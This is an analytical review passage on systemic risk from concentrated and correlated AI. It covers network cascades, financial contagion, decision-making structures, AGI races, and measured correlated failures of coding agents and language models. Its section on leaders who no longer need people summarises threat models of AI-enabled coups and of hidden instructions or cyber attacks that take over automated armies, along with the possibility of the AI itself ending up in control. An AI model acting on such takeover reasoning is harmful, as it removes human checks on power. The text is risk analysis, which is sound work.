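The examples so far are of coinciding failures rather than cascades. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani et al., 2009) models cascades between two networks, such as a power grid and the computers that control it. Each power station is paired with one computer, and each needs the other to work. Stations are also linked at random to other stations, and computers to other computers. A station or computer works only while its partner works and it remains connected to the main group in its own network.

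The failure then spreads in steps:

1. Some power stations fail at random.
2. The computers that depended on them fail too.
3. Some of the remaining stations have lost their connection to the main grid. They shut down, and so do their computers.
4. The computer network has now lost more members and breaks up further. Computers outside its main group fail, along with the stations they control.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until nothing more breaks off or nothing is left.

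The outcome depends on p, the share of stations that survive the initial failure, and k, the average number of links that a station or computer has within its own network. For one network by itself, the share S still working at the end satisfies

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)).

The bracket is the chance that a given station has at least one link to the surviving group. In two interdependent networks, a station and its computer must both have such a link, so the bracket is squared:

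S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

This small change more than doubles the threshold that p must exceed for a main group to survive, from 1/k in a single network to 2.4554/k in two interdependent networks. With an average of four links, the thresholds are 25% and about 61%. The single network can lose up to three quarters of its members before its main group disappears, but the interdependent pair collapses once about 39% of the stations fail. The results below come from solving the two equations for k = 4.

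| Stations that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually, so its operators have some warning before it fails. In the interdependent networks, more than a third of the members still work after a 38% loss, but none work after a 40% loss. Testing them up to 38% would have given an engineer little reason to expect this collapse.

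Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, members with very many links, make a single network more robust to random failures but make interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in an interdependent network may depend on a poorly connected partner that the cascade soon cuts off. A large AI provider that needed one obscure supplier would have the same problem.

The review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) explains that networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly if few enough members of one depend on the other. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (2015) describes research finding that backups for the best-connected members also make the system more robust. This suggests that hospitals and power companies could reduce the danger of sudden collapse by keeping some of their work independent of AI.

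The one-to-one dependence is the least realistic part of the model. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) criticises it for misrepresenting real structures. Some real facilities have several suppliers and keep working until they lose them all, while others stop as soon as they lose one. The 61% threshold is therefore not a guide to any actual power grid or data centre.

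Kolt and colleagues describe a possible loop of this kind, in which AI systems control the water supply that cools the data centres they run on. They do not measure how common such loops are. Concentrated AI also differs from Buldyrev and colleagues' model, which starts with scattered failures among many members, each supporting at most one partner in the other network. A dominant AI provider might support thousands, so its failure would do most of its damage at once, and any cascade would add to that.

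### Dense links and large shocks

Connections can also protect a system. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) studied how a loss at one bank affects a network of banks that lend to one another. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, explains that the effect depends on whether the loss exceeds the total spare funds in the system. If it does not, a network in which every bank lends to every other is the most resilient, because each bank bears only a small part of the loss. *Networks* (2016), describing the same research, notes that these links spread the damage once losses are large enough.

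Suppose eleven banks each have 10 million in spare funds. One of them fails and cannot repay its debts to the others. Any creditor that loses more than its 10 million also fails and passes on the loss it could not cover.

| How the other ten banks are linked | Loss of 75 million | Loss of 150 million |
|---|---|---|
| The failed bank owes all ten equally | None fail | All ten fail |
| The banks form a chain, each owing the next | Seven fail | All ten fail |
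| The failed bank owes only a separate group of four | Four fail | Four fail |

The ten creditors lose 7.5 million each and survive when the loss is 75 million, but they lose 15 million each and all fail when it is 150 million. The separate group does worse than the fully linked banks in the small crisis and much better in the large one. A regulator who prepares for frequent small losses will therefore encourage links that make a rare large loss worse.

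AI services have a similar problem when customers of a failed provider move to its competitors. Suppose that every provider keeps spare capacity equal to 20% of its normal load. If a provider with 10% of all customers fails, the others can take them all because they have room for 18% of all customers. If a provider with 40% fails, the others have room for only 12%, and some may break down under the extra demand. Whether the other providers have room for the largest one's customers is therefore a better measure of safety than the number of providers.

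### AI agents in finance

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, apply these ideas to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper that gives their own views. They treat a group of agents built on the same underlying model as a fleet. For a single agent, they multiply the probability that it does something harmful by the severity of the harm and by how far the harm reaches. They then examine how the total changes as the fleet grows.

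The paper's main result concerns expected shortfall, a measure of tail risk that averages losses in the worst cases, such as the worst 0.1% of days. When agents fail independently, a bigger fleet has a smaller expected shortfall relative to its size. When they share a model, adding more agents cannot reduce this ratio below a certain floor.

If the thousand services have unrelated faults, an average of about 22 of them, or 2.2%, fail per day on the worst 0.1% of days. With a million services, that proportion falls to just over 1%, barely more than on an ordinary day. If the services share a model, the worst 0.1% of days are all days when the model breaks down, so every service fails, whether there are a thousand or a million.

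Nagaraj and Lee add ways for harm to spread between agents. Agents that copy one another multiply the harm, and if they copy more when markets are under stress, they can fail together without any common fault. An agent that an attacker has compromised can also persuade others to act badly, so cutting the technical connections between them may not stop the spread. The floor matters even more when an attacker is involved. If an attacker gains more by reaching more agents, but the attack takes the same effort to prepare, a larger fleet is a more attractive target. Each firm will also spend too little on prevention, since part of the benefit goes to others.

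Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and later detection cannot remove the floor, and that authorities must limit shared dependence on any single model beforehand. Their argument about shared faults is sound. Their stronger claim, that detection is useless against irreversible harm, follows almost directly from their assumption that no review can intercept an irreversible action. That assumption is false where a bank can delay a large payment for an hour while somebody checks it, and detection may work in such cases. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting the model to real data to others.

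Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, did try to estimate the size of the effect. They consider investors whose AI systems make similar predictions and then learn from prices that those predictions have influenced. The strength of this feedback is

r = φρβ/λ′,

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the similarity of the AI systems' signals, β is how strongly predictions alter what they predict, and λ′ is how much trading moves prices. An initial loss grows by a factor of 1/(1−r). If r is 0.35, a loss of $100 million causes another $35 million, which causes about $12 million more, and so on to a total of about $154 million.

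Meng and Chen use the reported holdings of 10,957 US investment managers between 2013 and 2024 to estimate that φ is about 0.70, ρ about 0.60 and β about 0.28. They estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger. A 54% increase would take a financial crisis that would otherwise cost $7 trillion past the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe, but it would not turn an ordinary market fall into one.

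The estimates are weaker than their precision makes them seem. Meng and Chen infer the share of institutions that use AI from how similar managers' investments have become, but investments can become similar for other reasons, such as the popularity of index funds. They estimate β from how long prices stay away from their estimated fundamental values. They acknowledge that proving cause and effect would require an outside event that interrupted the AI predictions.

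They also tested whether AI users stay equally alike in good and bad times, as their theory predicts. From calm to stressful periods, the spread of returns rose by 8% among AI-using institutions, which could easily be chance, and by 41% among the others. This fits the theory, but the data are quarterly and cover few crises, so the test could have missed a real change among the AI users.

The model's most useful idea about backups is that investors who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves, so leaving the shared system becomes harder than joining it was. If this is right, manual work is a weaker substitute after ten years of dependence than after one, and an organisation that tested its manual procedures at the start cannot assume that they still work.

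### What the models assume

All these results depend on how strongly failures are connected, and in most of the models the researchers choose that strength themselves. Even an accurate correlation would not be enough to determine how likely mass failure is. In the example of the thousand services, a correlation of 0.1 came from a single model that was either working or completely broken. The same average, variance and correlation can arise if the services' shared failure rate varies smoothly from day to day. If that rate follows a beta distribution, a standard choice, more than half the services fail on the same day about once in 60 years, compared with about once in three years when a single model can break.

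The models also count failures without saying what each one costs, which depends on how people use AI.

These models rarely include human responses. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, nobody repairs a power station or reconnects a computer during the cascade. Engineers do both in real blackouts, so the model overestimates how long a failure lasts. Other simplifications make models underestimate harm. For example, the thousand services fail at random times, but an attacker would choose the day when a failure would do the most harm.

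It takes years of use to show that a shared model rarely breaks down. If a model has run for three years without a breakdown, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that it breaks down less than about once a year. Ruling out a rate of one day in 1,000 with the same confidence would take more than eight years without a breakdown. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so no model stays in use long enough to build up such a record.

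## One decision-maker or many: arguments and the historical record

Shared models and suppliers can make failures coincide even when everyone behaves sensibly. Concentrated control adds the danger that the few people in charge will decide badly or selfishly and nobody else will be able to stop them. Economists have long studied how an organisation's mistakes depend on the number of decision-makers and the way it combines their judgements.

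### Judges who must agree and judges who can act alone

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organizing people who evaluate projects and who sometimes approve bad ones and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it. In a polyarchy, any evaluator can approve a project without asking the others, so a project that one evaluator rejects may still be approved by another.

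Suppose that each judge approves a dangerous AI system 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, and that the judges' mistakes are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Chance of releasing a dangerous system | Chance of releasing a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 90% |
| Two judges, both must approve | 1% | 81% |
| Five judges, all must approve | 0.001% | 59% |
| Five judges, at least three must approve | 0.9% | 99.1% |
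| Five judges, any one can release | 41% | 99.999% |

A call to "decentralise" AI could mean adding inspectors, which provides plural oversight, or adding developers, which does not. These have opposite effects on the chance of a dangerous release. Five inspectors who must all agree will almost never let a dangerous system through, whereas five developers who each decide for themselves will release it 41% of the time, four times as often as a single developer would.

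Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, explains that a committee should require the smallest number of approvals at which a project's expected value is positive, given how the members voted. If half the systems are safe and the judges are as accurate as those in the table, three approvals out of five make the odds 9 to 1 that a system is safe. Four approvals make them 729 to 1, and five make them 59,049 to 1. A simple majority is therefore enough if a dangerous release does about as much harm as a safe one does good. The committee should require four approvals if the harm is 100 times the benefit, and all five if it is 1,000 times. If the harm is a million times the benefit, even a unanimous vote is not enough, and the committee needs more judges or more accurate ones.

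The figures change if the judges share a blind spot, such as a danger that the standard tests do not measure. If half of each judge's mistakes come from it, two judges who must agree approve a dangerous system about 5% of the time, compared with 1% for independent judges. Five developers who act alone release one about 28% of the time, down from 41%, because they tend to misjudge the same systems. Shared blind spots therefore greatly weaken oversight by several judges, but make having several developers somewhat less dangerous.

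### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examined what happens when each of several people can take a step that affects everybody. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be beneficial, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Everyone in this model wants what is best for all and makes an unbiased estimate, but the most optimistic person decides for the group. If the true harm is as large as the typical error in the estimates, one person wrongly acts about 16% of the time, and at least one of five people does so about 58% of the time. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to decide that a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large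 areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can pool their evidence, vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Even letting the tallest member of the group decide would help, because only one fallible judge could then act instead of five. The argument for a single AI project has the same structure. But a majority vote does better than a single judge, both in their simulations and in the table above, where it reduces the chance of a dangerous release from 10% to 0.9%. The curse is therefore a reason for developers to decide together, which they could do without merging. This works only if everyone accepts the result, because one company or country that goes ahead regardless can defeat the arrangement.

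Vetoes have the opposite problem. If any one of five inspectors can block a system, they will block 41% of safe ones. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto most resolutions. For AI, the damage from an unnecessary veto is usually easier to repair than the damage from a mistaken release. Inspectors can reconsider a blocked system later, but a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

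The historical evidence on acting alone is mixed, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought that was wrong. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a missile warning as a false alarm. It argues that society already punishes dissent so heavily that more conformity would do harm. One commenter replied that technology increasingly has global and irreversible effects.

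That reply is persuasive when applied to AI. Ellsberg revealed information, Tubman rescued people and Petrov declined to escalate, but none of them released a technology that could harm everyone. Petrov's case supports oversight by several people, because he was one more person who could stop a disaster.

### Why centralised systems have more extreme results

Sah also asked how concentrating political authority affects a country's fortunes. He compared rulers and senior officials to investment managers who each look after part of the country's wealth. If nobody can tell beforehand which managers are good, having fewer of them makes very good and very bad results more likely without changing the average return.

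Suppose that one decision-maker in ten is disastrous and destroys half of whatever they control. A country with a single ruler has a 10% chance of losing half its wealth. If ten people each control a tenth of it, and each is disastrous or not independently of the others, the chance of losing half is one in ten billion, and the chance of losing at least a fifth is about 1.3%. The average loss is 5% in both cases.

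The average can also get worse over time. Sah points out that a country may fall so far that it cannot easily recover, for example when it loses its credit and has to abandon investments already under way. A single bad dictator can cause such a fall in a few years. Good dictators elsewhere do not make up for it, because their successes do not help the ruined country.

Defenders of centralisation reply that a single authority can coordinate better, and that a society with only a few powerful posts will take more care over filling them. Sah accepts both points but thinks them limited. Coordination takes time and depends on messages that people can misunderstand. China selected officials by examination for about two thousand years, but once a selection system is well understood, candidates can pass through coaching rather than ability. The qualities a country needs also change faster than its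 examinations do. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found that the quality of management varies more over time when a few managers choose all the successors, because one poor judge of people can fill a whole organisation with bad appointments.

Sah's argument favours many decision-makers, while the unilateralist's curse seems to favour few, because they rest on different assumptions about how far the harm from one bad decision spreads. In Sah's model, each decision-maker can ruin only his or her own share. If any of the ten in the example could ruin the whole country, the chance of ruin would be 65%, compared with 10% under a single ruler. How many developers the world should have therefore depends largely on whether one bad model harms only its own users. Poor medical advice from a chatbot harms only the people who use it,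 so having several chatbots limits the damage. But a model that helped someone start an epidemic would also harm people who had never used it, so each additional developer would add to the danger.

### Racing

The calculations so far assume that the number of developers does not affect how well each one judges. But competition could worsen their judgement by giving them a reason to release a model before testing it properly.

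Much of this debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing China would be dangerous because China might win, the race might cause a war, and humans might lose control of the AI. They see little sign so far that China is determined to race, so an American programme could provoke a race.

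A war could result even if neither country wanted one. Governments can count a rival's missiles but find it hard to measure its AI, so each might overestimate its own chances of winning. Each might also be tempted to strike first, fearing that a sudden advance would let the other find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that other scholars, such as James Fearon, think even a far more intelligent AI would struggle to overcome a rival's countermeasures. But fear of such an advance could still make leaders act hastily in a crisis.

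*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the prospect of a shared catastrophe, however large, does not slow the race between developers. The catastrophe would hurt each developer equally whoever caused it, so it cancels out when a developer decides whether to go first.

Suppose any hasty release has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and going first is worth 100 to a developer. If its rival is about to release a system anyway, the developer gives up the 100 by holding back and the risk stays at 10%, however harmful the catastrophe would be.

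The result depends on the assumption that the developer's caution has no effect on the chance of catastrophe. If holding back lowered that chance from 10% to 9%, a developer that cared only about its own losses would do better to wait whenever it would lose more than 10,000 in a catastrophe. Real developers probably affect the risk to some extent, for example by sharing safety methods or persuading a rival to slow down. The model is best read as explaining why fear alone may not stop a race, and why developers might welcome a rule that bound all of them.

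Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in several independent ways, some of them long after AGI exists. If three independent dangers each had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. Learning how to make AI systems follow human intentions, which researchers call alignment, would remove only one of those dangers, because people could still misuse a perfectly obedient system. That weakens the case for racing, but it also limits what a single cautious project could achieve, since its own leaders might misuse the system.

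### One AGI project or several

The most detailed comparison of the alternatives is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They consider what would happen if the US government merged the leading American developers or shut down all but one.

A merger would end the race between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could achieve some of the same benefit while leaving the companies separate. Competition also helps safety, because companies look for faults in rivals' models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

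The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the companies' computing power might extend the American lead and give the project time to pause before a dangerous step. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats the option to pause as a priority. Under its proposals, the project would keep measuring how difficult alignment is and might be able to halt if it is not on course to succeed. But China might respond to the pooling by merging its own developers, stealing the American model or blockading Taiwan, on which chip supplies depend. Forethought also warns that politicians who set up a project to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

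Critics of the note argued that it had missed the strongest reason to centralise. Each AGI project might produce an unsafe system, and one such system may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so fewer projects are safer. This argument is a form of the unilateralist's curse, and it is sound but incomplete. If developers train similar systems by similar methods, their outcomes are related, which brings the risk from five projects closer to the risk from one. More projects also mean more chances to solve alignment. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of finding and sharing a reliable alignment method, the chance that at least one does so is 41%, the same figure as for releasing a dangerous system. Whether more projects are safer then depends on whether one such discovery can protect everybody from one dangerous system.

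Having several developers also gives thieves more targets, and a thief needs to break into only one to obtain a powerful model. If each of five companies has a 5% chance of a successful theft in a given year, the chance that at least one loses its model is about 23%. A merged project would be safer unless its own risk exceeded 23%, more than four times that of each company. Its risk could be that high, because the project would have a better model to steal and would attract more determined attacks. Forethought considers it unclear which effect is larger. It believes the government could protect several companies well enough, but critics doubt all of them would meet the same standard.

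The clearest disadvantage of a single project is the power it would give its leaders. No rival would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so its leaders could keep them for themselves. It would also be closer to the government than several companies could be, so there would be fewer independent organisations to resist an abuse. The government could require the project to share its models and accept outside checks, but Forethought points out that leaders could reverse that policy. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to keep selling useful products to survive.

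Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power. The conclusion depends on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thought that chance much higher could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single project. Sah's point about bad dictators also applies to a single AI project. Some critics feared that a president would appoint an incompetent or reckless director, and with one project there would be no better-run alternative.

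There are options between one unchecked project and an unregulated market. Forethought suggests that a central project could train and test the basic models while several companies adapt and sell them. Alternatively, separate companies could keep developing models but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. The second design keeps many developers but gives one body a veto, so it addresses the unilateralist's curse without giving one organisation control of every model. A single approving body would still make mistakes, but requiring approval from two independent bodies would reduce them.

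A worldwide project would also remove the race between countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such a project would let developers spend more on safety without fear of being overtaken. It also notes that the project might need more cooperation between governments than they have ever achieved, and could become powerful compared with any single member state. If the project went wrong, no country outside it would have a comparable system.

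### When leaders no longer need people to obey

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak a plan, and workers can strike. Several recent papers argue that AI could weaken these checks by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, whereas one that relied on advanced AI might need only a few. In its hypothetical example, a company executive and a handful of trusted researchers have unrestricted access to an unreleased model. If nobody supervises them, they can gradually use it to gain power for themselves.

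Suppose that a coup requires 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing or giving the plan away. The probability that at least one does so is 88%. If AI systems could replace 17 of them, that probability would fall to 27% for the remaining three. The replacements would not restore the lost protection if they were copies of one model, because they would probably all obey or all refuse. A developer could train the model to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so more consistently than soldiers do. But anyone with the authority to retrain it might be able to remove the refusal from every copy at once.

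*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes several ways to take over an automated army. A foreign enemy could break into its computers, an employee could hide instructions in its software, or a sitting leader could turn it against the courts and parliament. The paper notes that a cyber attack on such an army is especially tempting because attackers can take control of the weapons as well as disable them.

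Popular protest is also a check on governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that rulers have had to avoid angering their police and soldiers, or the part of the population those forces come from, because the forces could overthrow the government or stand aside while others did. AI surveillance could help a government identify and stop unrest before it grew. A ruler who also had automated security forces would have less reason to fear the army or the public.

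These arguments are plausible, but they describe systems more capable and more widely installed than any army is known to have. After taking control by force, coup leaders must also keep food, electricity and money moving, and the people who run those services can refuse to cooperate as long as machines can't replace them too. The danger therefore depends on how much of the government and economy AI controls at the time. Critics add that conspirators who gave AI that much authority would have few people left to supervise it, so the AI could end up in control instead of them.

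Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, extends the argument from soldiers to workers. In the tail risk he describes, which he considers possible but perhaps unlikely, human-level AI concentrates the world economy in a few companies. Governments eager for growth and worried about foreign rivals give those companies special legal treatment. The companies then buy up much of the energy and transport industries and become partners in national security. They could punish a country by cutting off software it depends on, with an effect much like that of a national strike.

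Until now, he argues, wealthy and powerful people have needed a large population to work, invent and fight. This gave them a reason to accept public education and welfare, which industrial countries introduced partly to prevent revolution. If machines did the work, the wealthy would have less reason to keep paying for them, and the unemployed could no longer strike. Proposals to give everybody an income from AI profits would face the same difficulty, because the people expected to pay would need nothing from the recipients.

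Carvalho distinguishes this mechanism from the market power of AI companies. Cheap and widely available AI could prevent a few companies from dominating, but it would not restore employers' need for workers. Even a competitive AI industry might therefore leave most people with little political influence. He also suggests that people might stop learning skills because they could not compete with machines. Output could then shrink, contrary to optimists' expectations of rapid growth.

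This would happen more slowly than a coup. The argument also assumes that machines would replace nearly all kinds of work, including physical work, and that people would lose their economic power before they used their votes to prevent it. Carvalho proposes stronger competition policy and changes to political institutions, both of which are easier to introduce while governments still depend on ordinary people.

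### What the record of autocracies shows

No AI developer has had the power these arguments describe, but many national leaders have. If Sah is right, autocracies should produce both the best and the worst results, because so much depends on one person. Sah mentions Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Park Chung Hee of South Korea, who presided over rapid growth, and Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda. He adds that people who cite Singapore and South Korea as evidence for strong leadership forget that many other developing countries under dictators did badly.

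Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira tested Sah's prediction in *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance* (2002). They found that growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies, and that both the fastest- and slowest-growing countries tended to be autocratic. This fits the prediction but does not prove that autocracy caused the variation. Countries that depend on oil or a single crop also have unstable growth, and many of them have had autocratic governments for other reasons.

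Countries often change leaders because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth under different leaders can mislead. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided much of this problem by studying 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents, such as Mao Zedong in 1976 and Mozambique's Samora Machel, whose plane crashed in 1986. The economy is unlikely to have determined when these leaders died. Jones and Olken compared growth in the years before and after each death and tested whether it changed more than usual for a similar period.

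It did, and the effect was strongest in autocracies, especially where few institutions limited the leader's power. By the study's estimate, a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which would make a country about 16% richer after ten years. The study is good evidence that individual leaders matter more when others cannot restrain them. It does not show that autocracies grow more slowly on average, because the deaths of good and bad leaders both count as evidence that leaders matter.

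William Easterly and Steven Pennings argued in *Leader Value Added* (2020) that growth during a leader's time in office is a poor measure of what the leader contributed, because so much of it reflects chance and the country's circumstances. They could identify a clear contribution for only a small minority of leaders. That undermines many stories about brilliant dictators, but it is less damaging to Jones and Olken, who tested whether leaders matter as a group and did not need to identify the good ones.

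Official statistics may also be misleading. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared reported growth with satellite measurements of night-time light. He found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, which suggests that autocratic governments exaggerate their growth. Some of the best results in the historical record may therefore be overstated. The worst results are harder to dismiss, since autocratic governments have little reason to make their results look worse.

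Famine is a more direct comparison for catastrophic risk. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because elected leaders must face voters and a free press reports hunger early enough for them to act. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people while the government kept the policies that had caused it. Officials afraid to report bad harvests also misled the leadership, which, according to Sen, believed it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did.

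In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared examined how that famine happened. They cite estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. Rural areas as a whole still had enough food to avoid mass starvation, yet more people died in places that produced more food per person. They support the explanation that the government applied one rule across the country, deciding in advance how much grain to take and taking a larger share from productive regions. On this account, a shortage became a catastrophe because the government could not adjust when harvests fell short.

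Sen's claim depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. Olivier Rubin challenged it in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), citing cases such as Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. But those crises killed far fewer people than China's. The evidence supports the weaker claim that democracy makes the largest famines much less likely, though it does not always prevent famine.

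A system that avoids the worst case also doesn't necessarily have the best average outcome. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had caused in total. India had avoided a sudden catastrophe but tolerated a continuous loss that attracted less attention. Someone comparing the two countries by tail risk would prefer India's system, but might not after counting all the deaths.

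### How far the comparison applies to AI

Information failures are the part of this history that applies most directly to AI. A developer can misunderstand its own model if employees fear reporting faults and outsiders cannot inspect it. This can happen in any organisation where bad news is unwelcome and one set of instructions governs many decisions, even without a dictator or an especially capable AI.

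The growth studies are a weaker guide to AI companies. They cover well over a hundred countries over several decades, whereas only a few companies build frontier models. An AI company is also subject to courts, customers and investors in ways that a dictator is not. There is therefore no equivalent of the 1.5 percentage point estimate for a chief executive, even if the underlying problem is the same in both cases, that nobody can overrule the leader.

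In other respects the history may understate the danger. China's famine stayed within one country, so it was not a planetary-scale shock. Other governments made their own decisions about food. Users of a dominant AI model live in many countries, so national borders would give them less protection from a mistake by its developer.

An autocrat's death can also give a country the chance to change course. China began its market reforms within three years of Mao's death, when his successors were free to abandon his policies. A ruler with loyal AI systems could order them to keep enforcing the same policies indefinitely, and the next generation might not get a similar chance.

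## Experiments on whether different AI models fail together

Mathematical models of shared failure depend on how strongly the failures of separate systems are connected, which researchers have mostly had to assume. They can measure this by giving several systems the same tasks and counting how often they fail on the same ones. Researchers did this with ordinary software decades before they tested AI models this way.

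### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Some engineers in the 1980s hoped to make software more reliable by asking several teams to write the same program. A computer would run all the versions at once and accept the majority's answer. This method, called N-version programming, works very well if the versions fail independently. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand, two or more of them will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

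*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

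Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility was that testing catches the unusual mistakes and misses the common ones.

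Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend beyond this one small program. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

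### AI agents repeat the test

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave AI coding agents the same task. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 initial test cases, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million more. But two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected by chance.

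Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric error. The task called for the smallest circle containing three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using different agents reduced shared failures only slightly. Two faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs 65% of the time when they came from the same agent and 55% of the time when they came from different agents.

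Ron and colleagues nevertheless see their results as evidence for N-version programming. They tried every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting helped, especially in the worst case, but it cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. It removed about two thirds of the failures on average. If the failures had been unrelated, it would have removed more than 99.9%, leaving the average group with less than one failure per million cases.

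### How often models give the same wrong answer

Two accurate language models agree on most questions because both are right. To isolate shared errors, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They used models' published answers from two leaderboards, HuggingFace's and Stanford University's Helm.

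| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it measures how similar their mistakes are, not how often a backup fails when the main model does.

Kim and colleagues then examined what made two models agree more often. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and about 13 points more often on Helm. Sharing a developer added only 2 points on Helm.

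Using models from different companies is a weak guarantee of different mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Some of the agreement comes from the questions themselves. Examiners try to write tempting wrong answers, so people would also choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, they appear to share a mistake. This affects accurate models most. If 5% of the key is wrong, those questions account for at most a tenth of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 50%, but up to half of those of a model that scores 90%. Part of the apparent link between accuracy and similarity could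 therefore come from faulty keys.

In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 employers each rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. With 20 employers, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews if the rankings were unrelated, but about 20% got none when each employer used a randomly chosen language model. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so rejecting them everywhere was not always an error.

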